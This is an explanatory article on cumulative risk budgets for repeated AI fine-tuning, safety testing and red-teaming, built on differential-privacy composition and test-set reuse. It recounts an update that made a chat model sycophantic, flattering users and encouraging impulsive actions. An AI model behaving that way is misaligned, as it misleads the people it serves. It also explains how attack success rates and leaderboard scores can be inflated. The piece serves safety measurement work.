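# Cumulative budgets for repeated fine-tuning, testing and red-teaming of an AI model

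## What is repeated on a model, and what could a budget count?

A cumulative budget is a limit on the total harm or error that a series of operations may cause, with a rule for how much each operation counts toward it. Statistical agencies and technology companies already use such budgets to protect personal data through differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the results of a randomised computation barely depend on any one person's record. Each use of the data adds a known amount of privacy loss, and proven rules give the total loss over many uses. The data holder can stop answering questions when that total reaches a chosen limit.

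AI developers also repeat the same procedures on a model. They retrain it several times a year, run each version through the same tests, and send it thousands of prompts to see whether it misbehaves. Whether similar accounting could track the accumulated risk is an open question, and the answer depends largely on what one wants to count.

### One model over a year

Suppose a company releases five updates to its chat assistant's model in a year. Each update comes from *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a trained model on new data. For each update, the engineers train twelve candidates with slightly different data or settings and release the best. The company therefore trains sixty candidates in the year, and users see five of them.

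All sixty go through the same safety test, a list of 500 harmful requests, such as requests for help building a phishing website. The engineers keep these requests out of training, so the list is a *held-out test set*, a set of examples reserved for estimating how the model will perform on new cases. The score is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer under a stated protocol. Suppose the model begins the year at 4%, or 20 of the 500 requests.

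The words "under a stated protocol" matter because the rate depends on how the test is run. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate counts goals reached, whatever the number of attempts, so a tester can raise it by allowing more tries per request. The rate also depends on the judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether an answer was harmful. In one of their worked examples, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected scores are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. If the company in the example switches judges in June, it can't treat the difference between its January and December scores as a change in safety.

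The company also employs a red team, whose job is to attack the model. Over the year, the team sends 4,000 *red-team queries*, prompts that test whether the model can be made to behave harmfully. Team members read each answer before writing the next prompt. The engineers do something similar when they look at the scores of one batch of candidates before deciding how to train the next. A step is *adaptive* if someone chooses it in light of earlier results. Many standard statistical guarantees assume that the analyst fixed the question before seeing the data, and adaptive steps break that assumption.

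Now suppose the company accepts an update if its attack success rate is no more than two percentage points above that of the version it replaces, and each of the five updates raises the true rate by one point. All five will usually pass, and the model ends the year at 9%, more than double its starting rate. This can happen without carelessness, because a one-point rise is hard to tell from noise. With 500 requests and a rate near 4%, the standard error is about 0.9 points.

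Comparing every version with January's would catch that sort of drift. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a harder case, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in about a year. For each, engineers often tested many small training changes separately and then combined them. The update of April 25, 2025 combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to the company's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward for thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which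 had been limiting sycophancy.

The standing tests and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. A budget that added up the damage each change showed in those tests would have recorded almost none.

### Four meanings of "cumulative risk"

At least four different quantities go by this name, and they can move independently of one another.

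The most literal is the change in the model's behaviour. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey of how safety changes as AI systems are repeatedly modified, define it for one update as the measured risk of the new version minus that of the old, with the same judge and the same test conditions for both:

$$\Delta r_t = r(S_{t+1}) - r(S_t)$$

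Here $S_t$ is the system before the update and $r$ is the measured risk of one kind of harm. Summing these differences over the year cancels the intermediate versions and leaves December's risk minus January's, which is five points in the example. Behavioural change therefore adds up in a trivial sense, but the total is known only after the updates have been made. It does not limit how much the sixth update can change the risk, and a later repair can add a negative term.

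A test can also stop measuring safety accurately even though the model's safety hasn't changed. Suppose all twelve candidates for an update have a true attack success rate of 4%. Their scores will scatter around 4% by chance, and the engineers will pick the lowest. If the twelve errors were independent, the lowest score would average about 2.6%. In practice the candidates share the same 500 requests, so their errors are correlated and the effect is probably smaller. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that choosing a model on a held-out set and then reporting its score on that set is known to overstate its performance. When earlier scores guide the choices, the resulting gap between test score and true performance is called adaptive overfitting. However, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites evidence that heavily reused benchmarks often stay useful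 for longer than worst-case theory suggests. The remedy is also different, since 500 fresh requests would restore the measurement without changing the model.

Then there is the chance that a rare failure happens at least once. If a prompt produces a harmful answer with probability $p$ on each independent try, the probability of at least one harmful answer in $K$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that when an attack samples 392 answers to each request, a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance overall. Similarly, if the company's red team runs 4,000 queries, a failure that occurs once in 2,000 has about an 86% chance of appearing at least once. These chances rise with the number of tries, even though the model and its failure rate stay the same. Gong and colleagues therefore want to keep risk rates separate from cumulative exposure. A harmful answer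 may do damage if a user receives it, but may lead to a fix if a red-teamer does, so a budget that counted both equally would penalise the company for looking for failures.

The last quantity is the chance that the company ever approves a bad update. Approving an update that doesn't meet the stated standard is a *false acceptance*. Suppose each approval test has at most a 5% chance of passing a bad candidate. Over five updates, the chance of at least one false acceptance could be as high as 25% (or about 23% if every candidate were bad and the tests erred independently). To keep the total at 5%, the company can allow each test only 1%. That total is an *error budget*. Of the four quantities, it is the most like an ordinary budget, because the company fixes the total in advance and divides it among the tests. This works only if each test really has its stated error rate, which is doubtful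 if engineers have picked candidates by their scores on the same 500 requests.

None of these can simply be added to the others, because the first two are differences in a rate and the last two are probabilities of different events. Even within the first, Gong and colleagues recommend measuring different harms separately unless someone has specified a rule for combining them. For example, a five-point rise on phishing requests and a five-point fall on privacy leaks don't obviously cancel out.

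### Differential privacy

Privacy researchers have also found that steps that are harmless alone can be harmful in sequence. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) gives the example of a company with 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000. It then hires a 26th, Rick, and updates the average to $505,000. Each figure seems innocuous alone, but anyone who has both can work out that Rick earns $630,000 (26 times the new average, minus 25 times the old).

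Exact answers make this subtraction possible, so differential privacy adds random noise to the answers. The definition comes from a 2006 conference paper. The later journal version, *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), calls two datasets neighbours if they are identical except that one includes one more person's data. A computation is private if every possible output has nearly the same probability on neighbouring datasets. Someone who sees the output then learns almost the same things whether or not that person took part.

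In the general form that Fioretto and colleagues use, a randomised computation $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the *privacy loss*. When $\delta$ is zero, $\varepsilon$ bounds how far one record can shift the logarithm of the probability of any output, so smaller values mean more privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the output can't depend on the data at all, which makes it perfectly private but useless. The number $\delta$ (delta) is, loosely, the probability with which the guarantee may fail. Practitioners set it far below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of people in the data, because a computation that published one randomly chosen person's full record would expose each person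 with a probability of only $1/n$ but would clearly not be private.

Suppose 40 people answer a health survey, and 12 of them, including Alice, report having diabetes. Without Alice's record, the count is 11. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, and this maximum change is the *sensitivity* of the query. To reach a privacy loss of $\varepsilon$ with $\delta = 0$, the data holder adds noise to the count from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero, and sets the distribution's scale to the sensitivity divided by $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the scale is 2.

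If the published answer is 14, its probability density is proportional to $e^{-|14-12|/2}$ with Alice in the data and to $e^{-|14-11|/2}$ without her. The ratio is $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65, and no other answer gives a larger one. An outsider who thought there was a 50% chance that Alice's record was in the survey could therefore raise that estimate to at most 62%, however much they knew about the other 39 people. This protection makes the published count less accurate. It is off by 2 on average, and by 6 or more about one time in twenty, which is a large error for a true count of 12 but a negligible one for a count of 12,000.

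Asking the same question many times uses up the protection, because the noise in the answers averages out. Composition theorems bound the total privacy loss over a sequence of answers, based on the loss from each one. In the simplest theorem, the epsilons just add. Software can then enforce a limit on the total. *Counting Queries*, a tutorial from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a short program with a total budget of $\varepsilon = 1$. The first query uses 0.5. The second would use 0.8, bringing the total to 1.3, so the program stops with an error instead of answering.

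This refusal makes the privacy budget attractive as a model for safety, but it depends on knowing a query's maximum privacy loss in advance. Dwork and colleagues distinguish $\varepsilon$, which is a policy choice, from sensitivity, which is a property of the query and doesn't depend on the data, so the data holder can calculate that maximum before answering. An engineer about to fine-tune a chat model on 10,000 new conversations has no comparable upper bound on how far the attack success rate might rise.

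The guarantee of differential privacy also doesn't cover every harm. If a medical study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premium. Under differential privacy, that isn't a privacy loss, because the finding would have been the same without that smoker's record.

There is no standard method for keeping a single safety budget for an AI model. Standards came late even for privacy, where NIST has described differential privacy as relatively mature but hard to adopt well without them. NIST's own *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) became final only in March 2025. For safety, the theory is missing too. Gong and colleagues list as an open problem which safety properties could degrade by only a bounded amount over a sequence of different updates, and under what assumptions such a bound would hold.

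Parts of such a budget already exist in fields that mostly had other purposes. Privacy research provides the composition theorems and, less obviously, a way to protect a test set from overuse. Statisticians have long studied rare events and how to divide an error rate among many tests. Medical-device regulators have had to deal with approved algorithms whose makers keep wanting to revise them, much like the company with five updates. Machine learning research provides measurements of how fine-tuning affects a model's safety.

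## How does differential privacy add up losses over many uses?

The simplest composition theorem, in which the epsilons add, follows from multiplying probabilities. Suppose a data holder answers $k$ questions about a dataset, each with a privacy loss of at most $\varepsilon$ and with $\delta = 0$. An outsider who wants to know whether Alice's record is in the data can compare how probable the answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$ would be with her record (dataset $D$) and without it (dataset $D'$). In both cases, the probability of the whole sequence is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The ratio is therefore also a product:

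$$\frac{\Pr[y_1, \dots, y_k \mid D]}{\Pr[y_1, \dots, y_k \mid D']} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\Pr[y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, D]}{\Pr[y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, D']} \le e^{k\varepsilon}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) expresses the loss from a series of analyses this way. If each answer has $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 100 answers have a total loss of at most 10. The epsilons also add up when they differ between steps, and so do the deltas.

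The losses still add up in the same way when each step depends on earlier results, which privacy researchers call *adaptive composition*. For example, someone might pick the seventh question after reading the first six answers. That choice depends on the data only through those answers, so given those answers it is equally probable under $D$ and $D'$ and cancels out of the ratio.

A total of 10 is still a very weak guarantee. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, an outsider who started out 50% sure that Alice's record was in the data could end up 99.995% sure.

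### Why the total can grow with the square root of the number of steps

The loss reaches 10 only if all 100 answers leak as much as they can and all point the same way. The survey technique *randomised response* shows how unlikely that is. Suppose each answer is a "yes" or "no" to whether Alice's record is in the data, and a biased coin makes it true 52.5% of the time and false otherwise. The ratio of the two probabilities is $e^{0.1}$, so each answer has a privacy loss of 0.1. If her record is there, every "yes" adds 0.1 to the total and every "no" subtracts 0.1. The total reaches 10 only if all 100 answers are "yes", which has a probability of about $10^{-28}$.

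True and false answers are almost equally common, so each answer adds only 0.005 on average, or 0.5 over the whole series. Because independent random variations partly cancel, the standard deviation of the sum grows with the square root of the number of steps, and is about $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$ here. A bound that may fail with probability 0.00001 must be several standard deviations above 0.5, but it can still be far below 10.

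This toy case is also the worst case, because one can reproduce any differentially private computation by running randomised response with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ and then processing its output. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath proved this result, which Rogers and colleagues use.

In 2010, Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan turned the idea into the *advanced composition* theorem. It covers $k$ adaptive steps that are each $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private. For any extra failure probability $\delta' > 0$ that the data holder is willing to accept, the whole sequence has

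$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2k \ln(1/\delta')} + k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon} - 1), \qquad \delta_{\text{total}} = k\delta + \delta'.$$

The square-root term covers the chance variation, and the other term covers the average gain, which for small $\varepsilon$ is at most about $k\varepsilon^2$. For 100 steps at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with $\delta = 0$ and $\delta' = 0.00001$, the two terms are 4.80 and 1.05, so the total is 5.85.

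### Rényi and zero-concentrated accounting

Later methods keep more information about each step and convert it to an epsilon only at the end. They use the Rényi divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, define it for an order $\lambda$ as

$$D_\lambda(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{\lambda - 1} \ln \sum_y P(y)\, r(y)^{\lambda - 1}.$$

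Here $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of the output with and without Alice's record, and $r(y) = P(y)/Q(y)$ is the likelihood ratio for an output $y$. For continuous outputs, an integral replaces the sum. The formula averages the likelihood ratio after raising it to a power, so higher orders give more weight to rare outputs that would reveal a lot about her. A computation satisfies *zero-concentrated differential privacy* with parameter $\rho$ (rho) if the divergence is at most $\rho\lambda$ at every order $\lambda$, including when $P$ and $Q$ are swapped. Rényi differential privacy, a related definition, bounds the divergence at one chosen order.

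Likelihood ratios multiply over a sequence of steps, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the rhos simply add. A step with a privacy loss of $\varepsilon$ and no $\delta$ has a rho of at most $\varepsilon^2/2$. In the example, that is 0.005 per step and 0.5 for all 100. The conversion back is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)},$$

which gives 0.5 + 4.80, or about 5.3. The table shows the totals for other numbers of steps, all with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per step. Basic composition needs no $\delta$, and the other two columns use 0.00001.

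| Steps | Basic | Advanced | Zero-concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.85 | 5.3 |
| 400 | 40 | 13.8 | 11.6 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 153 | 98 |

For ten steps, plain addition gives the smallest bound. Advanced composition gives a smaller bound than plain addition only from 29 steps onward. Between 100 and 400 steps, the zero-concentrated total roughly doubles, which is consistent with growth in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. By 10,000 steps, the average gain makes up half of that total, and beyond that point the growth becomes increasingly linear.

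The gap between 5.85 and 5.3 is mostly because the first figure comes from an older proof. Whitehouse and colleagues also state a version of advanced composition that bounds the average gain more tightly, and it too gives 5.3. Neither figure is exact. Calculating the full distribution of the loss for 100 randomised responses gives a total of about 4.3. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that software can do such exact calculations efficiently for long sequences of steps.

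Better accounting means less noise for the same guarantee. Suppose the data holder wants a total loss of 1 over 100 counts. With basic composition, each count can use only 0.01 and needs Laplace noise with a scale of 100. With zero-concentrated accounting, each can use about 0.02, so a scale of 49 is enough.

### Budgets chosen along the way

These theorems let the analyst choose questions along the way, but the number of steps and the epsilon of each must be fixed in advance. Analysts often want to choose those along the way as well. Someone who has nearly finished may want to use the rest of the budget on one accurate answer, while someone who is stuck may want to spread it over more questions. Rogers and colleagues give the example of a program that keeps running noisy queries until an answer exceeds a threshold. It could run for any number of rounds, so it has no fixed epsilon before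 it starts.

Differential privacy has two tools for tracking losses over many uses. A *privacy filter* guarantees that the whole interaction stays within a preset total by either allowing each step or stopping the process before it. A *privacy odometer* has no preset total and instead reports a running upper bound on the loss so far. With high probability, all of its bounds are correct.

For basic composition, one can add the epsilons as they are used, and the sum works as both a filter and an odometer. Rogers and colleagues show that advanced composition can fail when the epsilons actually used are put into its formula in the same way. Their counterexample is an analyst who uses randomised response repeatedly, watches the evidence build up, and stops as soon as it is unusually strong. The advanced bound has a small chance of failing at any fixed stopping point, but an analyst who chooses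 when to stop gets many chances to catch it failing, much like a researcher who keeps collecting data until a result becomes significant.

An odometer's bound has to hold at every possible stopping point, and Rogers and colleagues prove that this unavoidably makes it looser. Their own odometer is looser than advanced composition by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{\log\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of records. That factor grows extremely slowly. A filter only has to enforce one total, so it can match advanced composition up to a constant. Rogers and colleagues add that the gap between filters and odometers disappears at the very small deltas usual in privacy work.

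Those constants made the first filters impractical, and Whitehouse and colleagues removed them. Their filter tracks the sum of the squared epsilons and stops the analyst before

$$\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)\sum_i \varepsilon_i^2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i^2$$

exceeds the preset total. With a total of 5.3 and $\delta = 0.00001$, the squares may add up to 1. The analyst could run 100 steps at 0.1, or run 50 of them and then decide to spend the rest on two much more accurate answers at 0.5. The flexibility costs nothing compared with a plan made in advance.

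The most exact accounting methods don't carry over as neatly when the analyst chooses each computation after seeing earlier answers. Suppose that after one answer, the analyst can choose between two further computations. One nearly always leaks a little, and the other usually leaks nothing but occasionally leaks a lot, so neither is worse in every respect. A filter based on exact accounting checks each option separately, and both may fit the budget. But the analyst can choose based on the first answer, each time taking whichever computation adds more to the evidence, and this can leak more than always choosing the same one.

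In *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026) construct such a failure from steps that add Gaussian noise to calculations on random samples of the data. These steps are the main building block of private machine learning. Regehr and colleagues independently proved that exact filters can fail, but also showed that for a broad class of steps, the true epsilon and delta exceed the intended ones by a factor that grows at most with the logarithm of the number of steps. Filters that use a single number, such as an epsilon or a rho, avoid the problem because two numbers can always be ranked, so the worse option doesn't depend on the first answer.

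In some cases the data holder can restore part of the epsilon it deducted from the privacy budget. *Privacy accounting εconomics* (Hartmann, Bindschaedler and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that flips a fair coin, releases a noisy answer on heads and releases nothing about the data on tails. The data holder has to reserve the full epsilon beforehand, but can restore all of it after tails because nobody has learned anything about any record. The paper's composition theorem, checked with the proof assistant Lean, allows this for any program with a separate proven bound for each output. The theorem simply adds the bounds, so it helps most when the number of steps is small or moderate.

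### What makes the accounting valid

All of these methods rely on the same few properties:

- Every step has a worst-case bound. It holds for all neighbouring datasets and, apart from the small probability $\delta$, for all outputs. An average measured in past runs wouldn't do, because the proofs need a limit on what the next step can add.
- The data holder enforces the bound by adding noise. It therefore doesn't depend on analysts behaving well, or on attackers being unskilled or lacking other information.
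- The bound still holds when someone chooses a step in light of earlier answers. If the size or number of steps may also change along the way, the data holder needs a filter or odometer that someone has proved valid for that case.
- Processing an answer causes no further loss. Anyone can average published answers, combine them with other data or train a model on them, so the data holder only needs to count the steps that touch the original records.

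The owner of a test set can meet these conditions by adding noise to the scores, but fine-tuning usually has no worst-case bound on how much safety the model loses.

### Budgets in use

A valid accounting rule doesn't protect anyone if the limit keeps changing. In 2016, Apple began using differential privacy to collect data such as the emojis and new words that people typed. Its software added noise on the user's device. Apple didn't publicly explain its privacy budget, but Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked it out by decompiling the software, changing its settings and watching what it sent.

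Each record had a privacy loss of 1 or 2, in line with the research literature, but the daily allowance totaled 16. It covered two new words at a loss of 2 each, plus ten links into apps, one emoji and one search at 1 each. The links weren't yet working on the Mac, so the actual maximum there was 6 a day. On the iPhone version examined, it was 14. The allowance renewed every day, and any unused part carried over. Someone who typed no emojis for 20 days and then typed 20 in ten languages could send ten records that day and ten the next.

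At 6 a day, the total privacy loss on a Mac could reach 180 in a month. Advanced composition doesn't help, because with daily losses this large its bound for a month is higher than the plain sum. A renewing allowance limits how fast privacy loss accumulates, but not the total. Apple sent the records without user or device identifiers, but Tang and colleagues left open how much protection that adds.

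A company or agency that publishes many different things about the same people must also decide which losses to add together. Küchler, Viand and colleagues (2025) point out in *DPolicy* that such releases usually come with separate guarantees, often for different definitions of what to protect. Wikimedia's statistics on viewing and editing, for example, use different definitions of a user and different time scales. Treating releases separately can understate the risk. Suppose an attacker is 75% sure from one model that someone was in its training data, and an independent attack on another model gives the same result. If the attacker knows that the person was in both datasets or in neither, the two odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1, which makes the attacker 90% sure.

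A single global limit for all uses doesn't work well either. The total soon becomes too large to give a meaningful guarantee, and Küchler and colleagues consider the worst-case attacker effectively unconstrained once epsilon reaches about 7. Different uses also need different limits. An epsilon below 1 may be fine for counts but is usually too small for training a useful machine learning model, and a limit that suits training would be far too loose for a single count.

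The DPolicy system keeps many budgets at once, each set by a rule. The rule specifies which releases it covers, the assumptions about the setting, and how much loss is allowed. A release has to satisfy every rule that covers it. For example, each person might have a total budget of 10, with a budget of 3 for each high-risk attribute and 7 for each low-risk attribute. Administrators can also set a budget ten times as large that covers both ordinary releases and machine learning models that outsiders can query but not inspect. The ordinary releases must still fit within the smaller budget. These numbers are only illustrations.

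The unit of protection matters as much as the limit. Many organisations that publish every month protect only one month of a person's contributions. Suppose a computation on a whole year's data has a rho of 0.01 for one month of someone's records. For a person who contributed in all twelve months, the guaranteed rho is $12^2 \times 0.01$, or 1.44. Running the same computation twelve times would only multiply rho by twelve, to 0.12, so an organisation that confuses the two cases could understate the loss by a factor of twelve.

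Cyffers (2025) argues in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that epsilon is hard to choose because privacy risk itself is hard to estimate, and that every serious method has this difficulty. Critics of differential privacy often say that nobody knows how to choose epsilon, and Cyffers worries that this complaint leads organisations to put off using differential privacy or to choose methods that only look simpler. One older method, k-anonymity, makes each person's record look the same as those of at least $k - 1$ others, but applying it twice to the same data can let someone identify an individual.

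Cyffers thinks that the order of magnitude of epsilon matters more than its precise value, and that what the budget covers matters even more. An organisation can report a smaller epsilon by trusting a central server, by leaving some of the data out of the accounting, or, as Apple did, by advertising the loss per record. Even the order of magnitude needs context, such as the number of possible answers. If a phone reports one of two options and the report is true 75% of the time, epsilon is about 1.1. With 3,790 emojis and the same 75% rate, epsilon is about 9.3, because the phone is so unlikely to report any particular wrong emoji.

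This is a good defence of differential privacy against weaker methods, but it is less useful for deciding whether the next release may go ahead. An order-of-magnitude estimate is enough to object to 16 a day, but an administrator can't use it to choose between limits of 3 and 7 for a column of health data, even though the higher limit lets an outsider's odds shift about 55 times as far.

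## Why does reusing a test set mislead, and how can privacy methods help?

A test score estimates how a model does across a whole *population* of cases, such as all the harmful requests that users might send, from a random sample of them. If the developer chose the model before seeing any results on that sample, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the score is likely to be from the true rate. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on competition leaderboards, start from the version for many models. For $k$ models chosen in advance and $n$ test items, the probability that any score is off by more than $\tau$ is at most

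$$2k\,e^{-2\tau^2 n}.$$

With 10,000 test items and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. The margin therefore grows slowly as more models are tested, as long as nobody uses the scores to design new ones.

For any given model, only a small fraction of possible samples are badly misleading, and the proof adds up those fractions over the $k$ models to get the bound. This doesn't work when earlier scores on the same items guide the choice of model, because the choice then depends on which items happen to be in the sample. The scores may have steered the developer towards a model for which this sample is misleading. To cover that case, the sum has to include every model the developer would have built if the scores had been different, and there can be vastly more of those than the $k$ models that were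 tested.

### A majority vote of random guesses

Suppose a test has 10,000 yes/no questions, half with the answer "yes". Someone who has never read the questions submits 1,000 lists of coin-flip answers. Each list has a true accuracy of 50%, and the scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The bound holds so far, since even the best of the 1,000 lists will rarely score above 52%.

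The attacker now keeps every list that scored above 50% and flips every answer in the lists that scored below, which raises the average score to about 50.4%. The attacker then answers each question by a majority vote of the 1,000 lists. On a typical question, about 504 lists are right and 496 are wrong, a lead of 8 votes. The lead varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 32 votes, so the majority is right about 60% of the time.

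On new questions the lists are still coin flips, and the vote is right 50% of the time. The test score is ten points too high, an error more than four times the bound for 1,000 models chosen in advance. The expected error is roughly $0.32\sqrt{k/n}$ while $k$ is well below $n$. The vote would score about 53% on the test set with 100 lists and about 79% with 10,000.

Blum and Hardt analyse a version that drops the low-scoring lists instead of flipping them, and prove that its error also grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. Rounding the scores helps only if it is coarser than about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is one point in this example. Kaggle, the competition website, limited how often people could submit and rounded scores to five decimal places, but that rounding is far too fine to help.

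Only the final vote in this attack is adaptive, because it depends on the scores. The attacker could have written all 1,000 lists in advance. An organiser who knew this could score the lists on one half of the questions and the vote on the other half, and the allowed error would be just 3.3 points. But in ordinary development almost any step may depend on earlier results, so the safe version of this remedy uses fresh items for every step. The amount of test data then grows in proportion to the number of steps.

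### Privacy for test items

The vote works because each score leaks a little about the answers to particular questions. The test owner can limit this leak with differential privacy, which treats each question like a person's record and adds noise to the scores so that a developer can't tailor a model to particular questions.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) formalized this idea as a theorem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. Processing a private answer causes no further privacy loss, so the developer's choice of the next model is private too. This holds however complicated the developer's reasoning is, and the test owner doesn't need to know that reasoning.

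The *transfer theorem* says that if the answers are private with respect to the test items and accurate on those items, they are accurate on the population. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof based on a thought experiment that doesn't itself use privacy. It supposes that, after publishing all the answers, the owner throws away the test set and draws a new one from all the test sets that could have produced those answers, each weighted by its probability given the answers. An outsider who sees only the answers couldn't tell that the set had been replaced. The answers must therefore be accurate on the redrawn set too, which is possible only if they are close to the average over all such sets.

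Privacy comes in when one compares that average with the population. Because the answers reveal so little about any single item, learning them barely changes the probability that a given item was in the test set. The average over the possible test sets must then be within about $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$ of the true population value. Adding the two gaps gives the theorem. Suppose that with probability at least $1 - \beta$ all answers are within $\alpha$ of the exact test scores, and that the whole interaction is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private. Then for any positive $c$ and $d$,

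$$\Pr\left[\text{some answer is off by more than } \alpha + (e^{\varepsilon} - 1) + c + 2d\right] \le \frac{\beta}{c} + \frac{\delta}{d}.$$

The error here is the distance from the population value, and $c$ and $d$ allow a little extra error in exchange for a smaller chance of failure.

Privacy accounting applies literally to test-set reuse. One of the $n$ test items can change a score by at most $1/n$, and the owner knows this limit before answering any query. If the owner adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each score, each answer has a rho of $1/(2n^2\sigma^2)$, and the rhos add up over adaptive queries. The owner can convert the total to an epsilon and then use the theorem to bound adaptive overfitting.

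However, the guarantee requires many test items. Suppose a developer wants 1,000 answers that are all within ten points of the truth, with 95% confidence. If the models are chosen in advance, 530 items are enough, but adaptive choices require about 530,000 with fresh items for every answer, or about 270,000 under the formula of Jung and colleagues. The privacy-based requirement grows with the square root of the number of answers, so it saves more items in longer sequences and none in short ones. With only 10,000 items, splitting them up gives about 28 answers this accurate, which is more than the formula can guarantee.

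Earlier proofs gave even worse bounds. In *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) had already found the best possible rate of growth, but with large constants. Jung and colleagues say that this literature had had little impact on practice, partly because its methods beat simple data splitting only on enormous datasets.

These figures hold for every possible strategy. Much less noise may be enough against a particular attack. In the majority-vote example, noise with a standard deviation of two points would cut the vote's expected score from 60% to about 52%.

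### Thresholdout

A test owner can save most of the budget by answering only when the developer would otherwise be misled. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, do this with an algorithm called Thresholdout. It uses two datasets: a training set, which the developer can use freely, and a held-out test set, which only the algorithm can see. The owner chooses a threshold, say four points, and a budget $B$. For each model or other quantity that the developer wants to check, Thresholdout does the following:

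1. It computes the score on the training set and the score on the held-out set.
2. It compares the gap between them with the threshold, after adding Laplace noise to the comparison.
3. If the gap is smaller, it reports the training score and leaves the budget alone.
4. If the gap is larger, it reports the held-out score with fresh noise, takes one unit from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
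5. Once the budget is used up, it stops answering.

In the common case, the developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree. The total privacy loss is at most $2B/(\sigma n)$, where $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise on the reported scores, so it depends on the budget $B$ but not on the number of questions. The required test size therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, as it does for models chosen in advance. It also grows with $B$ or roughly $\sqrt{B}$, whichever bound is better. Noise alone can occasionally trigger a deduction, but the proof shows that, with high probability, every deduction is for a question whose training score was off by more than half the error the owner will tolerate.

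Thresholdout would stop the majority-vote attack while using very little of its budget. Suppose there are also 10,000 training questions of the same kind. Each random list scores close to 50% on both sets, so the attacker receives 1,000 training scores, which are useless for guessing the held-out answers. The vote would then score about 60% on the training questions and 50% on the held-out ones. This gap exceeds the threshold, so Thresholdout reports about 50% and deducts one unit from the budget.

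Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on data with no signal. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough on both sets and had the same sign, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into one classifier. No classifier can have a true accuracy above 50% on such data, but this one scored over 63% on both sets, averaged over 100 runs. Because the analyst had used the held-out set to choose the attributes, that set could no longer be used to detect that the classifier was no better than chance.

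When Thresholdout handled every check, the reported accuracy was right to within the four-point threshold. In another experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak real connection to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. The best possible classifier for those data is right about 61% of the time, which is lower than the score that pure noise had produced with an ordinary test set.

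These experiments used much less protective noise than the proof requires. Under the theorem's constants, 1,000 questions with a budget of ten and a tolerance of ten points would need about 17 million held-out items. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend those constants for direct use, but without them the algorithm has no formal guarantee, though it is still a sensible precaution supported by experiments.

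A safety team could use Thresholdout with a practice list of harmful requests in place of the training set. The theorem doesn't require a practice list, because any guess at the score can take its place. The one-sided version would deduct from the budget only when a model looks safer on the practice list than on the held-out list.

### Counting the bits that leave the test set

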